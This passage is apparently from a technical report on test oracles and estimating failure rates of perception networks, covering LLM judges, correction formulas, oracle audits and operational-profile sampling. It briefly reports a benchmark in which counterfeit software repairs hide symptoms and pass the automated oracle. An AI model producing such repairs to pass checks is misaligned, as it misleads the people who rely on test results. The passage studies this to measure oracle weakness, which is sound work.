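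Testers should not use the monitor's verdicts to score the system it protects. Every output that gets through has passed the monitor, so the measured failure rate would be zero. Finding the true rate of remaining errors requires labels from another source, and SPROUT's example code calculates this rate only when such labels exist.

### Language models as judges

The oracles described so far need training on the task or on similar tasks. A large language model can judge an output from written instructions alone, and a vision-language model can also take the image as input.

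*LLM-Based Test Oracles* reviews 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as oracles themselves. It sorts the oracles by source of authority, meaning what a tester would cite to defend a verdict.

| Source of authority | What the verdict rests on | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of what the program should do | 35 |
| Implementation | The current code or its existing tests | 17 |
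| The model's own knowledge | Whatever the model learned in training | 17 |
| Human criteria | Criteria a person supplies for this judgement | 7 |
| Reference | Another implementation of the same program | 5 |
| Earlier version | What the program did before | 2 |
| Implicit | Crashes or malformed output | 0 |

By this account, the label "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict was produced but gives a tester no reason to trust it. A model has an external basis for its verdict when it checks an output against a written requirement or applies criteria from a safety engineer. A model that relies on its own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. The review's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure which sources lead to fewer errors.

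Of the 83 studies, 60 deal with hallucination, where a model asserts behaviour that the system does not show, and 44 observed it in their own results. Weak or missing checks, which let wrong outputs pass, are mentioned in 38 studies, while only 11 mention checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour. These counts do not measure how often each problem occurs. Missed failures may be even more common than they appear from these counts, since only 13 studies planted faults to see whether the oracle would catch them.

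Most of this evidence, 54 of the 83 studies, concerns ordinary software. Only two studies test machine-learning systems and two test automated driving, and both driving studies use metamorphic relations. In 65 studies, the language model writes a check, such as a line of code that compares two values, and something else carries it out. The model judges outputs itself in only 16. The review is therefore a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it offers little evidence of how well a model would judge a pedestrian detector.

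### Judging robots and driving

Newer studies come closer to perception. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a series of video frames of a simulated robot arm and an instruction such as "Pick up the orange", then asked whether the robot had succeeded.

In a pilot with 24 videos, four open models labelled every video a success, including all the failures. Their 100% accuracy on the successes would look impressive if reported alone. For a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, a judge like this would be right 99% of the time without ever detecting a failure.

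The main experiment tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos, half of them failures. Gemini recognised more of the successes, but GPT's passes were more often correct, which matters more for safety because a wrong pass is a missed failure. Saurabh and colleagues also found little correlation between the models' uncertainty and whether they were right, so a tester could not rely on sending only the uncertain verdicts to a person. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well judge better, but a tester would have to measure that.

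*VLTest* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge other vision-language models' answers to questions about altered images and text. The judge makes two checks in separate calls. In one, it decides whether the original reference answers still hold after the alteration, without seeing the output under test, so the output cannot influence it. In the other, it sees the output and calls it correct or incorrect, or abstains. A failure counts only if the reference answers still hold and the output is incorrect. This guards against keeping an old label for an image that has changed too much. But the same model makes both checks, so if it misreads the image, both may be wrong.

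*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses the language model GPT-4o mini to score answers to questions about road scenes. The judge gives marks from 1 to 10 for qualities such as obeying traffic rules. It receives the question, a human-written answer with its reasoning, and the answer under test, but not the image, so it relies on the human answer for what the scene contains. If the person who wrote that answer overlooked a woman by a hedge, the judge cannot detect the mistake and may mark down a system that correctly reported her. Someone also has to choose a pass mark before a score of 6 can be used to assess safety.

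*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn crash reports into simulated scenarios, but uses rules taken from California traffic law, such as stopping at a red light, to determine whether the car behaved correctly. The language model's mistakes can make a scenario unrealistic, but the pass criterion is written down, so an assessor can inspect it.

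### Who judges the judge?

One objection to all these methods is that they only move the oracle problem to the judging model. If that model's verdict is a prediction, the tester needs an oracle to check it, and if that oracle is also a model, it needs an oracle too. Eventually the tester has to rely on a person or a specification, which they could have used in the first place.

The usual reply is that people only have to check a sample of the verdicts to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and a judge with known error rates is useful even if it makes many mistakes. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* checked a model this way when choosing which papers to review. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 papers and rejected 2,067. Two authors then checked all 178 papers it had kept and a sample of 207 it had rejected, without seeing its decisions. They found that it should have kept only one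 of the 207, or about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 2.66%. This suggests that the model wrongly rejected about nine of the 1,860 papers that nobody checked, though the number could be as high as 50.

That is good enough for a literature review, where it removed the need to screen more than 1,800 papers by hand, but it would be far too weak for a safety claim. If the 207 items were outputs that a judge had passed, up to 2.66% of its passes could be wrong, which is 266 times a target of one in 10,000. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but showing by random checks that fewer than one pass in 10,000 is wrong would require people to label about as many outputs as testing the network directly.

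It takes less work to test the judge on outputs already known to be wrong. A few hundred would be enough to tell whether it catches 80% or 95% of failures. However, these outputs have to resemble the failures that will occur in use, and a collection of known failures leaves out the kinds nobody has noticed.

A measured error rate also holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. SelfChecker's accuracy estimates were off by about two percentage points before the digits were swapped and by almost 17 afterwards.

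The judge's measured error rate also depends on the labels used to check it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet images and found an accuracy of 74.7% against the original labels and 81.3% against revised ones. A tester considering GPT-4o as a judge of such images would therefore estimate its error rate at 25% with the original labels or 19% with the revised ones. Checking a sample against human labels ends the regress, but those labels also contain errors.

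## How do oracle errors distort the measured failure rate?

An oracle's missed failures lower the measured failure rate, and its false alarms raise it. A tester who knows how common each kind of error is can calculate their combined effect and, in principle, remove it. This applies to any source of verdicts, including human labels.

### The formula and its correction

Let p be the network's true failure probability, d the share of wrong outputs that the oracle fails, and f the share of correct outputs that it fails. Wrong outputs make up a share p of the tests and add dp to the rate of "fail" verdicts. Correct outputs make up the other 1 − p and add f(1 − p). The observed rate of "fail" verdicts is therefore

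a = dp + f(1 − p)

If the monitor used as an oracle in the earlier example caught 90% of wrong outputs instead of 80%, we would have p = 0.001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01. In a million tests, it would catch 900 real failures and raise 9,990 false alarms. The observed failure rate would be 0.01089, almost 11 times the true rate, even though the oracle would judge about 99% of the outputs correctly.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

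p = (a − f) / (d − f)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers. The correction works only if the oracle fails wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If d and f are equal, a does not depend on p, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when d and f are close.

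### Why the correction breaks down for rare failures

In practice, the tester has to estimate f. Suppose the oracle raises 100 false alarms on 10,000 outputs known to be correct. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The table shows the corrected failure rate for values of f across that range, with everything else unchanged.

| Value used for f | Corrected failure probability |
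|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.324% |
| 0.9% | 0.212% |
| 1.0% | 0.100% |
| 1.1% | −0.012% |
| 1.2% | −0.125% |

The result ranges from three times the true value to an impossible negative number. A mistake in d matters much less here, because using 80% or 100% instead of 90% gives 0.113% or 0.090%.

To bring the standard error down to a tenth of p, the tester would have to run the oracle on about 1.2 million outputs known to be correct, but could get the same precision without an oracle by labelling about 100,000 random outputs and counting the wrong ones. The newer method PPI++ starts with the failure rate among labelled outputs, then adjusts it using the difference between the oracle's "fail" rates on the whole test set and on the labelled sample. In this example, this would reduce the number of labels needed by at most about 7%.

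Ravikumar (2026) encountered this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which measured how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. The oracle was another language model, checked against human judgements. For the film catalogue, correcting for the oracle's errors produced negative rates for three of the four models. Ravikumar attributes this to the labelled sample, which included only three films missing from the catalogue. The published numbers suggest that the cause was instead f, the rate at which the oracle rejects items that are in the catalogue. The oracle's only mistake on the 43 labelled films was to reject one of the 40 that were in the catalogue, which gives an f of 2.5%. Three of the four measured rates were lower than that.

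*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Its judge raised three false alarms in 94 cases, so any observed rate below 3.2% is corrected to zero. In a safety report, that zero would look like a perfect network, but it only means that false alarms could account for every "fail" verdict. The study includes the uncertainty in d and f in its confidence intervals by drawing new values for both in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions.

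### When the oracle raises no alarm

If the oracle is perfect and n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n (derived in a later section). An imperfect oracle raises an alarm on each test with probability at least dp, so n tests without an alarm give an upper bound of about 3/n on dp, and therefore about 3/(nd) on p. False alarms cannot make this bound too low, because they only make a run without alarms less likely.

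| Share of failures caught (d) | Bound on p after 10,000 silent tests | Silent tests needed to show p is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 0.033% | 33,300 |
| 50% | 0.060% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 0.30% | 300,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

With a weak oracle, a tester who knows d can therefore still establish a low bound, but needs more tests. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary software. They also found that testers cannot always reach the confidence they want in the bound without very strong assumptions about how well the oracle detects failures. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the oracle cannot detect any of the network's failures, more tests with no reported failures will not remove that doubt.

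An oracle may also report no failures because it is broken. If an oracle wrongly fails 1% of correct outputs, the chance that it reports no failures in 1,000 independent tests is only about 1 in 23,000. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) describes a related fault in a system for testing robot software. A change cut off the robot's measurements, and the system recorded only zeros for about a day. It still passed two of its own checks because neither read the measurements.

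### Failures the oracle never detects

The value of d is an average over all types of failure. Suppose 90% of a detector's failures are people it misses in rain, and the oracle catches all of these. The other 10% are people it misses in the shadow of hedges, and the oracle catches none of these because the labellers overlooked them too. Overall, d is 90%. If engineers then retrain the detector and fix the rain failures, the oracle misses every remaining failure and d drops to zero. A tester who still uses 90% would report a bound of 3/(0.9n) after n tests with no detected failures, even though those tests provide no evidence about how often the detector misses people by the hedges.

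Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe a similar effect in ordinary software, where debugging tends to remove the faults that tests expose most easily and leave those that are harder to find. They call d the oracle's *coverage* and note that most authors assumed it was 100%. That assumption is reasonable when a person examines the results of a few tests, but an automated oracle usually checks only some of the conditions for correctness. They set f to zero because a tester can normally find and correct a false alarm. Doing so is harder when a neural network produces 10,890 alarms, nearly all false.

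Bertolino and Strigini calculate how likely a program is to be free of faults after T tests without an alarm. Let P be the probability of this before testing, and t the chance that one test exposes a faulty program. The value of t is the chance that the faulty program goes wrong on that test, multiplied by the oracle's coverage. A fault-free program passes every test, and a faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − t)^T. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is fault-free becomes

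P / (P + (1 − t)^T × (1 − P))

Suppose a program has a 10% prior probability of being correct and, if faulty, would fail on one test in 1,000. After 10,000 tests in which the oracle reports no failure, the probability that the program is correct rises to 99.96% if the oracle can detect every failure, 94% if it can detect half of them, and only 23% if it can detect 10%. If the oracle cannot detect the fault at all, the probability stays at 10%.

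They use the same reasoning to warn against reading a confidence level as the probability that a program is fault-free. If 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free and a series of tests exposes a faulty program 95% of the time, about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs will still pass. Only 200 of the 690 programs that pass, or 29%, are fault-free, although the tests give "95% confidence" in each.

The probability that a perception network is fault-free is of little use, since testers can probably always find some image it gets wrong. But the oracle plays the same role as in conventional programs. Doubling the oracle's coverage strengthens the conclusion from tests that report no failures about as much as doubling the number of tests. Bertolino and Strigini favour better error detection because it doesn't make the program more likely to fail in use.

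### Measuring d and f

The most direct way to estimate f and d is to run the oracle on cases whose correct verdict is already known. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends running the tests on a pool of correct programs and a pool of faulty ones, then reporting the share of each that the tests reject. The share of correct programs rejected estimates f, and the share of faulty programs rejected estimates d. Testers often create the faulty pool by planting faults, which is called *mutation testing*. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes this as the established way to measure an oracle's quality. For a pedestrian detector, a tester could take correct outputs from a simulator, delete the box around the person, and count how often the oracle rejects the altered output.

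This gives d only for deleted boxes. Bertolino and Strigini call planted faults untrustworthy for complex software, because real ones may look different.

Measuring f on known-correct cases avoids that difficulty, but measuring a small f still takes many cases. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested oracles for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. One oracle raised no false alarms in 3,960 runs of correct kernels, while another flagged 54 of 80. Many of the 3,960 runs shared inputs, so they do not support a confidence bound. Even if the runs had been independent, f could have been as high as 0.076%, more than seven times a target failure rate of one in 10,000.

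A person can also audit the alarms. In *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), 4 of 543 alarms were false, or 0.74%. This is the share of alarms that are false, whereas f is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm. An audit of alarms is not enough to calculate f, because it doesn't show how many of the outputs that raised no alarm were correct and how many were missed failures. Suppose an oracle raises 100 alarms in 10,000 tests, and 50 are false. If it missed no failures, 9,950 outputs were correct and f is about 0.5%. If it missed 5,000 failures, only 4,950 outputs were correct and f is about 1%.

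When failures are known to be rare, nearly all outputs are correct and this uncertainty in f is small. An audit of alarms is then more useful for removing false alarms from the count. In the example with 10,890 alarms, checking a random 1,000 of them would find about 83 real failures. This gives an estimate for dp of about 0.09%, with a standard error roughly a tenth as large. The tester can then divide by d to get p, without needing f.

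To find d for real failures, someone has to check outputs that the oracle passed. In the same example, 100 of the 989,110 passes are missed failures, so a random sample of 1,000 passes has only a 10% chance of including one.

The person checking must also work independently of the oracle. In an earlier round of Ravikumar's audit, the annotator chose from catalogue entries that the software under test had retrieved, and so never saw entries the software had missed. The audit therefore put the false-alarm rate at zero for the catalogue where the software made the most mistakes, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

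### Three audits from 2026

In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested six oracles with planted failures and an audit of alarms. The oracles check AI models' claims about scientific data, such as the position of a peak in an X-ray pattern, against physical laws and reference data. They caught every planted failure. A person then reviewed at least 100 alarms from each oracle and confirmed between 77.2% and 95.3% of them, depending on the oracle. The X-ray oracle had the lowest share of confirmed alarms. It rejects any claimed peak more than 0.5 degrees from a real one, and 16 of its 23 false alarms were for peaks within 1 degree of a real one.

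Kurban and colleagues derive an exact expression for the distortion, which in the notation used here is

a − p = f(1 − p) − p(1 − d)

If d is 100%, the last term disappears, and the measured failure rate exceeds the true rate by the share of tests that end in a false alarm. It cannot be too low. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed half of its X-ray checks. If 22.8% of those failures were false alarms, its true violation rate was about 39%.

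But the 100% figure comes from planted violations of the oracle's own rule, so the oracle may still miss many wrong answers that don't break that rule. When Kurban and colleagues applied a stricter standard of 0.1 degrees, 36 of 62 claims in one group were wrong but had passed.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted defects in the oracle instead of in the system under test. The oracle belongs to τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests, and it compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one a reference solution would produce. Chen tried 21 defective versions on each of three targets, and eight checks detected 56 of the 63 combinations. In six combinations, it was unclear whether the defect changed the oracle's behaviour. The checks detected 54 of the other 57, and all three misses involved the same defect, in which the oracle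 suppresses its own error messages. These figures measure how well the checks find a faulty oracle, not the oracle's d.

Chen's study also contains a real oracle failure from which d can be calculated. While computing its verdict, the oracle overwrote the agent's database with the reference solution and did not restore it. Chen's software scored each session again after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate over 4,320 sessions from 94.3% to 65.5%. No session changed from fail to pass, so measured against the corrected verdicts, the faulty oracle had raised no false alarms, but it had caught only 247 of 1,491 failures, a d of about 17%.

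The value of d also differed greatly between agents, from about 30% for Qwen3.8-Flash to less than 6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But the correction formula assumes that d and f are the same for the system under test as for the cases used to measure them. A tester who used the d measured on Qwen3.8-Flash to correct DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's measured failure rate of 2.0% would get 6.6%, while the rate after the replay was 35.6%.

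Tuzikov's benchmark tests whether AI models can repair faulty robot navigation software, and its oracle checks each repair by driving a simulated robot. In a comparison with independent labels, the oracle rejected one of six correct repairs and accepted two of eight incorrect ones. This suggests an f of 17% and a d of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% intervals run from under 1% to 64% for f and from 35% to 97% for d.

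Tuzikov then wrote 11 counterfeit repairs, which hide the symptom without removing the defect, and the oracle accepted all of them. A different decision rule, applied to the same recordings, rejected four of the counterfeits and none of five correct repairs. A looser threshold rejected seven counterfeits, but also one correct repair. The remaining four counterfeits passed under every rule Tuzikov tried. In one counterfeit, the software accepts a new setting but stores it where nothing reads it, and the robot moves as it would after a genuine repair. More tests or stricter thresholds cannot tell the two repairs apart using recordings of the robot's movement, so the oracle would need a record of which setting the software used.

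## How is the failure rate in use estimated from test results?

Even if every verdict is right, testing only gives a count of failures on the test inputs, while a safety argument needs the probability of failure on the inputs the network will receive in use. The simplest way to estimate that probability from the count is to draw the test inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in use. Other ways of choosing inputs can require fewer labels or reuse existing tests, but the tester then has to correct the estimate for how the inputs were chosen, which depends on knowing the profile.

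### Random samples from the profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the failure probability as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. If a tester draws n inputs from this profile and the network fails on k of them, the estimate of λ is k/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(λ(1 − λ)/n).

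If a network fails on 1% of inputs, a test on 1,000 labelled inputs estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But if the network fails on one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no failures, and the tester would need about a million labelled inputs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate.

It takes fewer labels to show that a network is below a limit p₀. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests that can tell a network with a lower failure probability p from one at the limit:

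n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of rejecting the better network and accepting the worse one. If both risks are 5%, both values are 1.645. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 and a better network that fails half as often, the formula then gives about 315,000 tests.

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but successive frames from a car's camera are not. A hundred frames of one pedestrian may provide little more evidence than a single frame, so the tester should draw test frames from different encounters.

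A camera that takes ten images a second records 36,000 an hour, so unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Finding out which of the network's outputs are wrong takes much more work than collecting the inputs.

### Reweighting a balanced test set

Existing test sets rarely follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect balanced data, because they want the network to do well in every category and may not yet know how people will use it.

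A hypothetical pedestrian detector, unlike SMIRK, works both by day and at night. In use, 90% of its inputs are daytime images, but its test set has equal numbers of day and night images.

| Condition | Share of inputs in use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Night | 10% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The network fails on 90 of the 2,000 images, or 4.5%. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of use, as in the example of cats and dogs, gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. The uncorrected figure is more than two and a half times as high.

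Balancing the test set reduces precision only slightly. After reweighting, the standard error is 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for 2,000 images drawn at random from the profile. But the balanced set gives a much better estimate for night driving alone, since a random sample would contain only about 200 night images.

Reweighting corrects how often each condition appears in the tests, but not the mix of inputs within a condition. If all the night images show streets with lamps, the calculation applies the failure rate for lit streets to all streets at night. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the conditions further until any two inputs in the same class are about equally likely to cause a failure, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. However, each class needs its own tests, because its failure rate must be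 estimated before it can be weighted.

### Choosing which inputs to label

*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, surveys 90 papers on testing with few labels and distinguishes two tasks that researchers often describe in similar terms. Fault detection aims to select the inputs on which the network does worst, while performance estimation aims to select inputs on which it does about as well as on the whole dataset. A failure rate estimated from a sample chosen for fault detection is far too high unless the tester corrects for how the sample was chosen.

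*Stratified sampling* divides the dataset into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. The most efficient plan, called Neyman allocation, assigns tests to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. In the day and night example, this means about 1,535 day images and 465 night images. With this plan, about 1,630 labels would match the precision of 2,000 labels sampled at random from the whole dataset. But the standard deviations depend on the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure, so testers use a substitute such as the network's confidence.

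*Unequal-probability sampling* goes further and gives each input its own chance of selection, πᵢ, which is higher for inputs that look likely to cause failures. The tester then divides each failure by its chance of selection:

estimate of λ = (1 / nN) Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the size of the dataset, n is the number of inputs drawn, and zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images and the network has low confidence on 1,000 of them. A tester makes each of these nine times as likely to be drawn as any other image. Each low-confidence image then has a 1/2,000 chance of being selected per draw, and each of the others has a 1/18,000 chance. In 200 draws, the tester can expect about 100 images of each kind. If the network fails on 30 of the low-confidence images and one of the others, the raw failure rate is 31/200, or 15.5%. The corrected estimate is (30 × 2,000 + 1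 × 18,000) / (200 × 10,000), or 3.9%.

This sample contains about four times as many failures as a random one would, which helps engineers improve the network. It also lowers the standard error from about 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points. However, each failure on a high-confidence image adds 0.9 points to the estimate, nine times as much as a failure on a low-confidence image. The estimate would have been 3.0% if the sample had contained no high-confidence failure, and 4.8% if it had contained two. If the chance of selection is proportional to one minus the confidence, an image with exactly 100% confidence can never be drawn, so the estimate excludes any failure on it.

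*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, including two earlier ones designed for neural networks. The first, CES (Li and colleagues, 2019), starts with a random sample and adds images so that the pattern of neuron outputs in the sample resembles the pattern in the whole dataset. The sample should then contain the same share of failures as the dataset. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo argued in 2021 that this wastes labels when a network is accurate, because the network gets nearly all the chosen images right. Their own method, DeepEST, uses images already in the sample to steer the search towards clusters of likely failures and occasionally picks an image at random. It then corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling.

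The comparison covered nine image classifiers and two steering networks, with each experiment repeated 30 times. The table shows the average number of failures found among 200 labelled images, with the network's confidence as the guide for methods that need one.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
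| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal-probability sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The methods differed much less in the accuracy of their estimates. Guerriero and colleagues conclude that all were about equally accurate except DeepEST and a two-stage method that picks a group and then an image from it. The two-stage method's estimates were sometimes far off after it found a failure on a confident image, for the reason shown above. In a few cases its error was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

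Stratified sampling was among the three best estimation methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling in 12. CES came first for the steering networks on one measure of error, although Guerriero and colleagues write that it never reached the top three. They recommend unequal-probability sampling for testers who want both a good estimate and many failures to learn from.

The classifiers in these experiments were wrong on 5% to 43% of inputs. If a network failed on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 200 would contain no failures 98% of the time. An unequal-probability sample might contain one or two, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on how well the network's confidence predicts its mistakes.

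### Dividing the input space into cells

Labelled images test a network only at those images, and it may fail on others that look almost the same. Dong and colleagues present a model that also counts these nearby failures. It develops an earlier version by an overlapping team, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Both papers explain the method with a dataset from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

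1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label. This is possible if inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart. The researchers estimated a separation of 0.004013 from the labelled points and chose square cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls in cell i. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each recorded point and adds up the bumps. The density at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels.
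3. Estimate the cell's failure probability λᵢ. The program draws random points from the cell, runs the network on them and counts the share of answers that differ from the cell's correct label.
4. Add up the results, weighting each cell by its probability of use: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

The last step repeats the day-and-night calculation with 62,500 conditions instead of two. A cell with labelled points from both classes gets a failure probability of 1, which is cautious.

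Images need a different approach because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dividing the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels into only two parts would give about 10^236 cells. Zhao and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then divided the compressed space into cells. They tested only the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and the 23,000 most probable for CIFAR-10, using altered versions of samples from each cell.

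The table gives the results for the Siemens example, two other artificial datasets and the two sets of images. The numbers for the images come from Zhao and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues show their later image results only as plots.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimate of λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
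| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | not given |

Comparing the third and fourth columns shows the effect of the profile. In the Siemens example, inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes, so weighting by use raises the estimate. For MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by about two-thirds because the network does better in the cells that carry the most weight. For CIFAR-10, it barely changes the estimate because the estimated profile is nearly flat.

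The comparison with the test error is less reassuring. If a test set is a random sample from the profile, its error rate is already an unbiased estimate of λ, so the model's estimate should be similar. For the sparse dataset, the model's estimate is only about a tenth of the test error, a gap too large to be chance unless the test set was very small. Dong and colleagues explain that networks trained on points in a square are much more robust than image classifiers. That robustness explains why the network rarely changes its answer within a cell, but it is no reason to think the answers are right.

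For images the discrepancy goes the other way, because the cells include artificially altered pictures that the network often gets wrong. The model assumes that every input in a cell is equally likely, but a real camera doesn't add random noise to each pixel in this way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in lighting, for example, may follow other distributions, and that a safety argument has to justify the choice of distribution.

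This assumption can affect which network looks better. Dong and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on deliberately altered images. Its error on ordinary test images was 16.3%, almost double the normal classifier's 8.5%, but the model gave it a lower estimated λ. Whether it would fail less often in use depends on how often such altered inputs occur there.

### The label of an empty cell

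The low estimates for the artificial datasets probably come largely from how the model labels its cells. If a cell contains a labelled point, the whole cell takes that point's label, as with the robustness oracle. But many cells are empty, and for these the program runs the network under test on random points in the cell and takes the most common answer as correct, so the network is tested against its own answers.

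This can hide most of a network's failures. In a simple example, the true boundary between two classes is a vertical line across the square, and the network places it 0.04 too far to the right. All its answers are then wrong in a strip ten cells wide, so if every part of the square is equally likely in use, the true failure probability is 4%. If all the cells in the strip are empty, the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere in nearly all of them. That answer wins the vote, and the measured failure probability in those cells is zero. Only the column of cells that the misplaced boundary runs through can contain any disagreement. It covers 0.4% of the square, and at most half the answers in it can differ from the majority, so the estimate cannot exceed 0.2%.

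Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, the network is then right more than half the time in each cell, so the majority label is always correct. But a tester who already knew that would know most of what the test is supposed to establish. With ten classes, the assumption isn't sufficient. A network that is right on 20% of a cell and gives the same wrong label to the other 80% is more accurate than random guessing, but the wrong label gets the majority vote.

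They expect failures in empty cells to be fairly rare if the network is good overall, but call this a strong assumption when there are "failure regions" where the network does worse than random labelling. They suggest finding a new way to detect these regions, or paying people to label more inputs. They also list building an accurate oracle as an unsolved difficulty of the approach.

A partial remedy would be to report the total probability that an input in use falls in an empty cell. If empty cells account for 2% of use, the vote can leave at most two percentage points of failures uncounted. If they account for 80%, the estimate is little evidence of how often the network is right. The image of the woman in the shadow of the hedge would fall in an empty cell if no labelled image resembled it. The pedestrian detector's consistent answer, "no pedestrian", would then be treated as the correct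 label.

The upper bounds depend on two further assumptions. The first is that the errors in the cells' estimates are all independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. In the Siemens example, the bumps that form the estimated profile have a width setting of 0.2, or 50 times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells share almost the same data and their errors will be similar. The second is that the numbers printed as variances are really standard deviations, because the printed bounds follow from them only in that case. If they are variances, the upper bound for the Siemens example should be about 0.88% instead of 0.49%.

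Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most probable cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming either an average failure rate or certain failure in the rest. Assuming certain failure adds 0.01 to λ, which is 100 times a limit of one in 10,000. Assuming the average rate is safe only if the network does no worse on rare inputs than on common ones, and it is more likely to do worse.

### When the profile is unknown

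All these methods need an operational profile, but nobody has recorded one for a new product. Wiesbrock proposes building the profile from a description of the operational design domain. The modeller lists everything that can occur, which for an automatic train includes types of track, signals and weather. The modeller then divides each attribute into classes, such as strong, moderate and weak wind. Each combination of classes needs a probability.

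The modeller specifies how common each class is on its own and describes the main dependencies with simple functions, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination of classes. Specifying these probabilities by hand would be impractical, since ten attributes with four classes each already give more than a million combinations. Testers can draw test cases from the model or use it to reweight tests they already have. If a combination makes up 6% of use but only 2% of the tests, each of those tests counts three times.

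This is useful for a test set like SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios, which contain every pair of settings but not in the proportions a driver would meet. Wiesbrock argues that even a rough profile is better than none, and reports earlier experiments in which rough profiles gave much better results than tests chosen to cover combinations. That seems right for common conditions, but for rare and dangerous ones the estimate is sensitive to assumed frequencies that may be little more than guesses. In the day and night example, a night share of 20% instead of 10% would raise the estimated failure probability from 1.7% to 2.4%.

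An alternative is to keep the results for different conditions separate and learn the profile during use. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and estimates the network's performance in each one. The data can come from running the network in "shadow mode", in which it processes real inputs but does not control the vehicle. An overall figure combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

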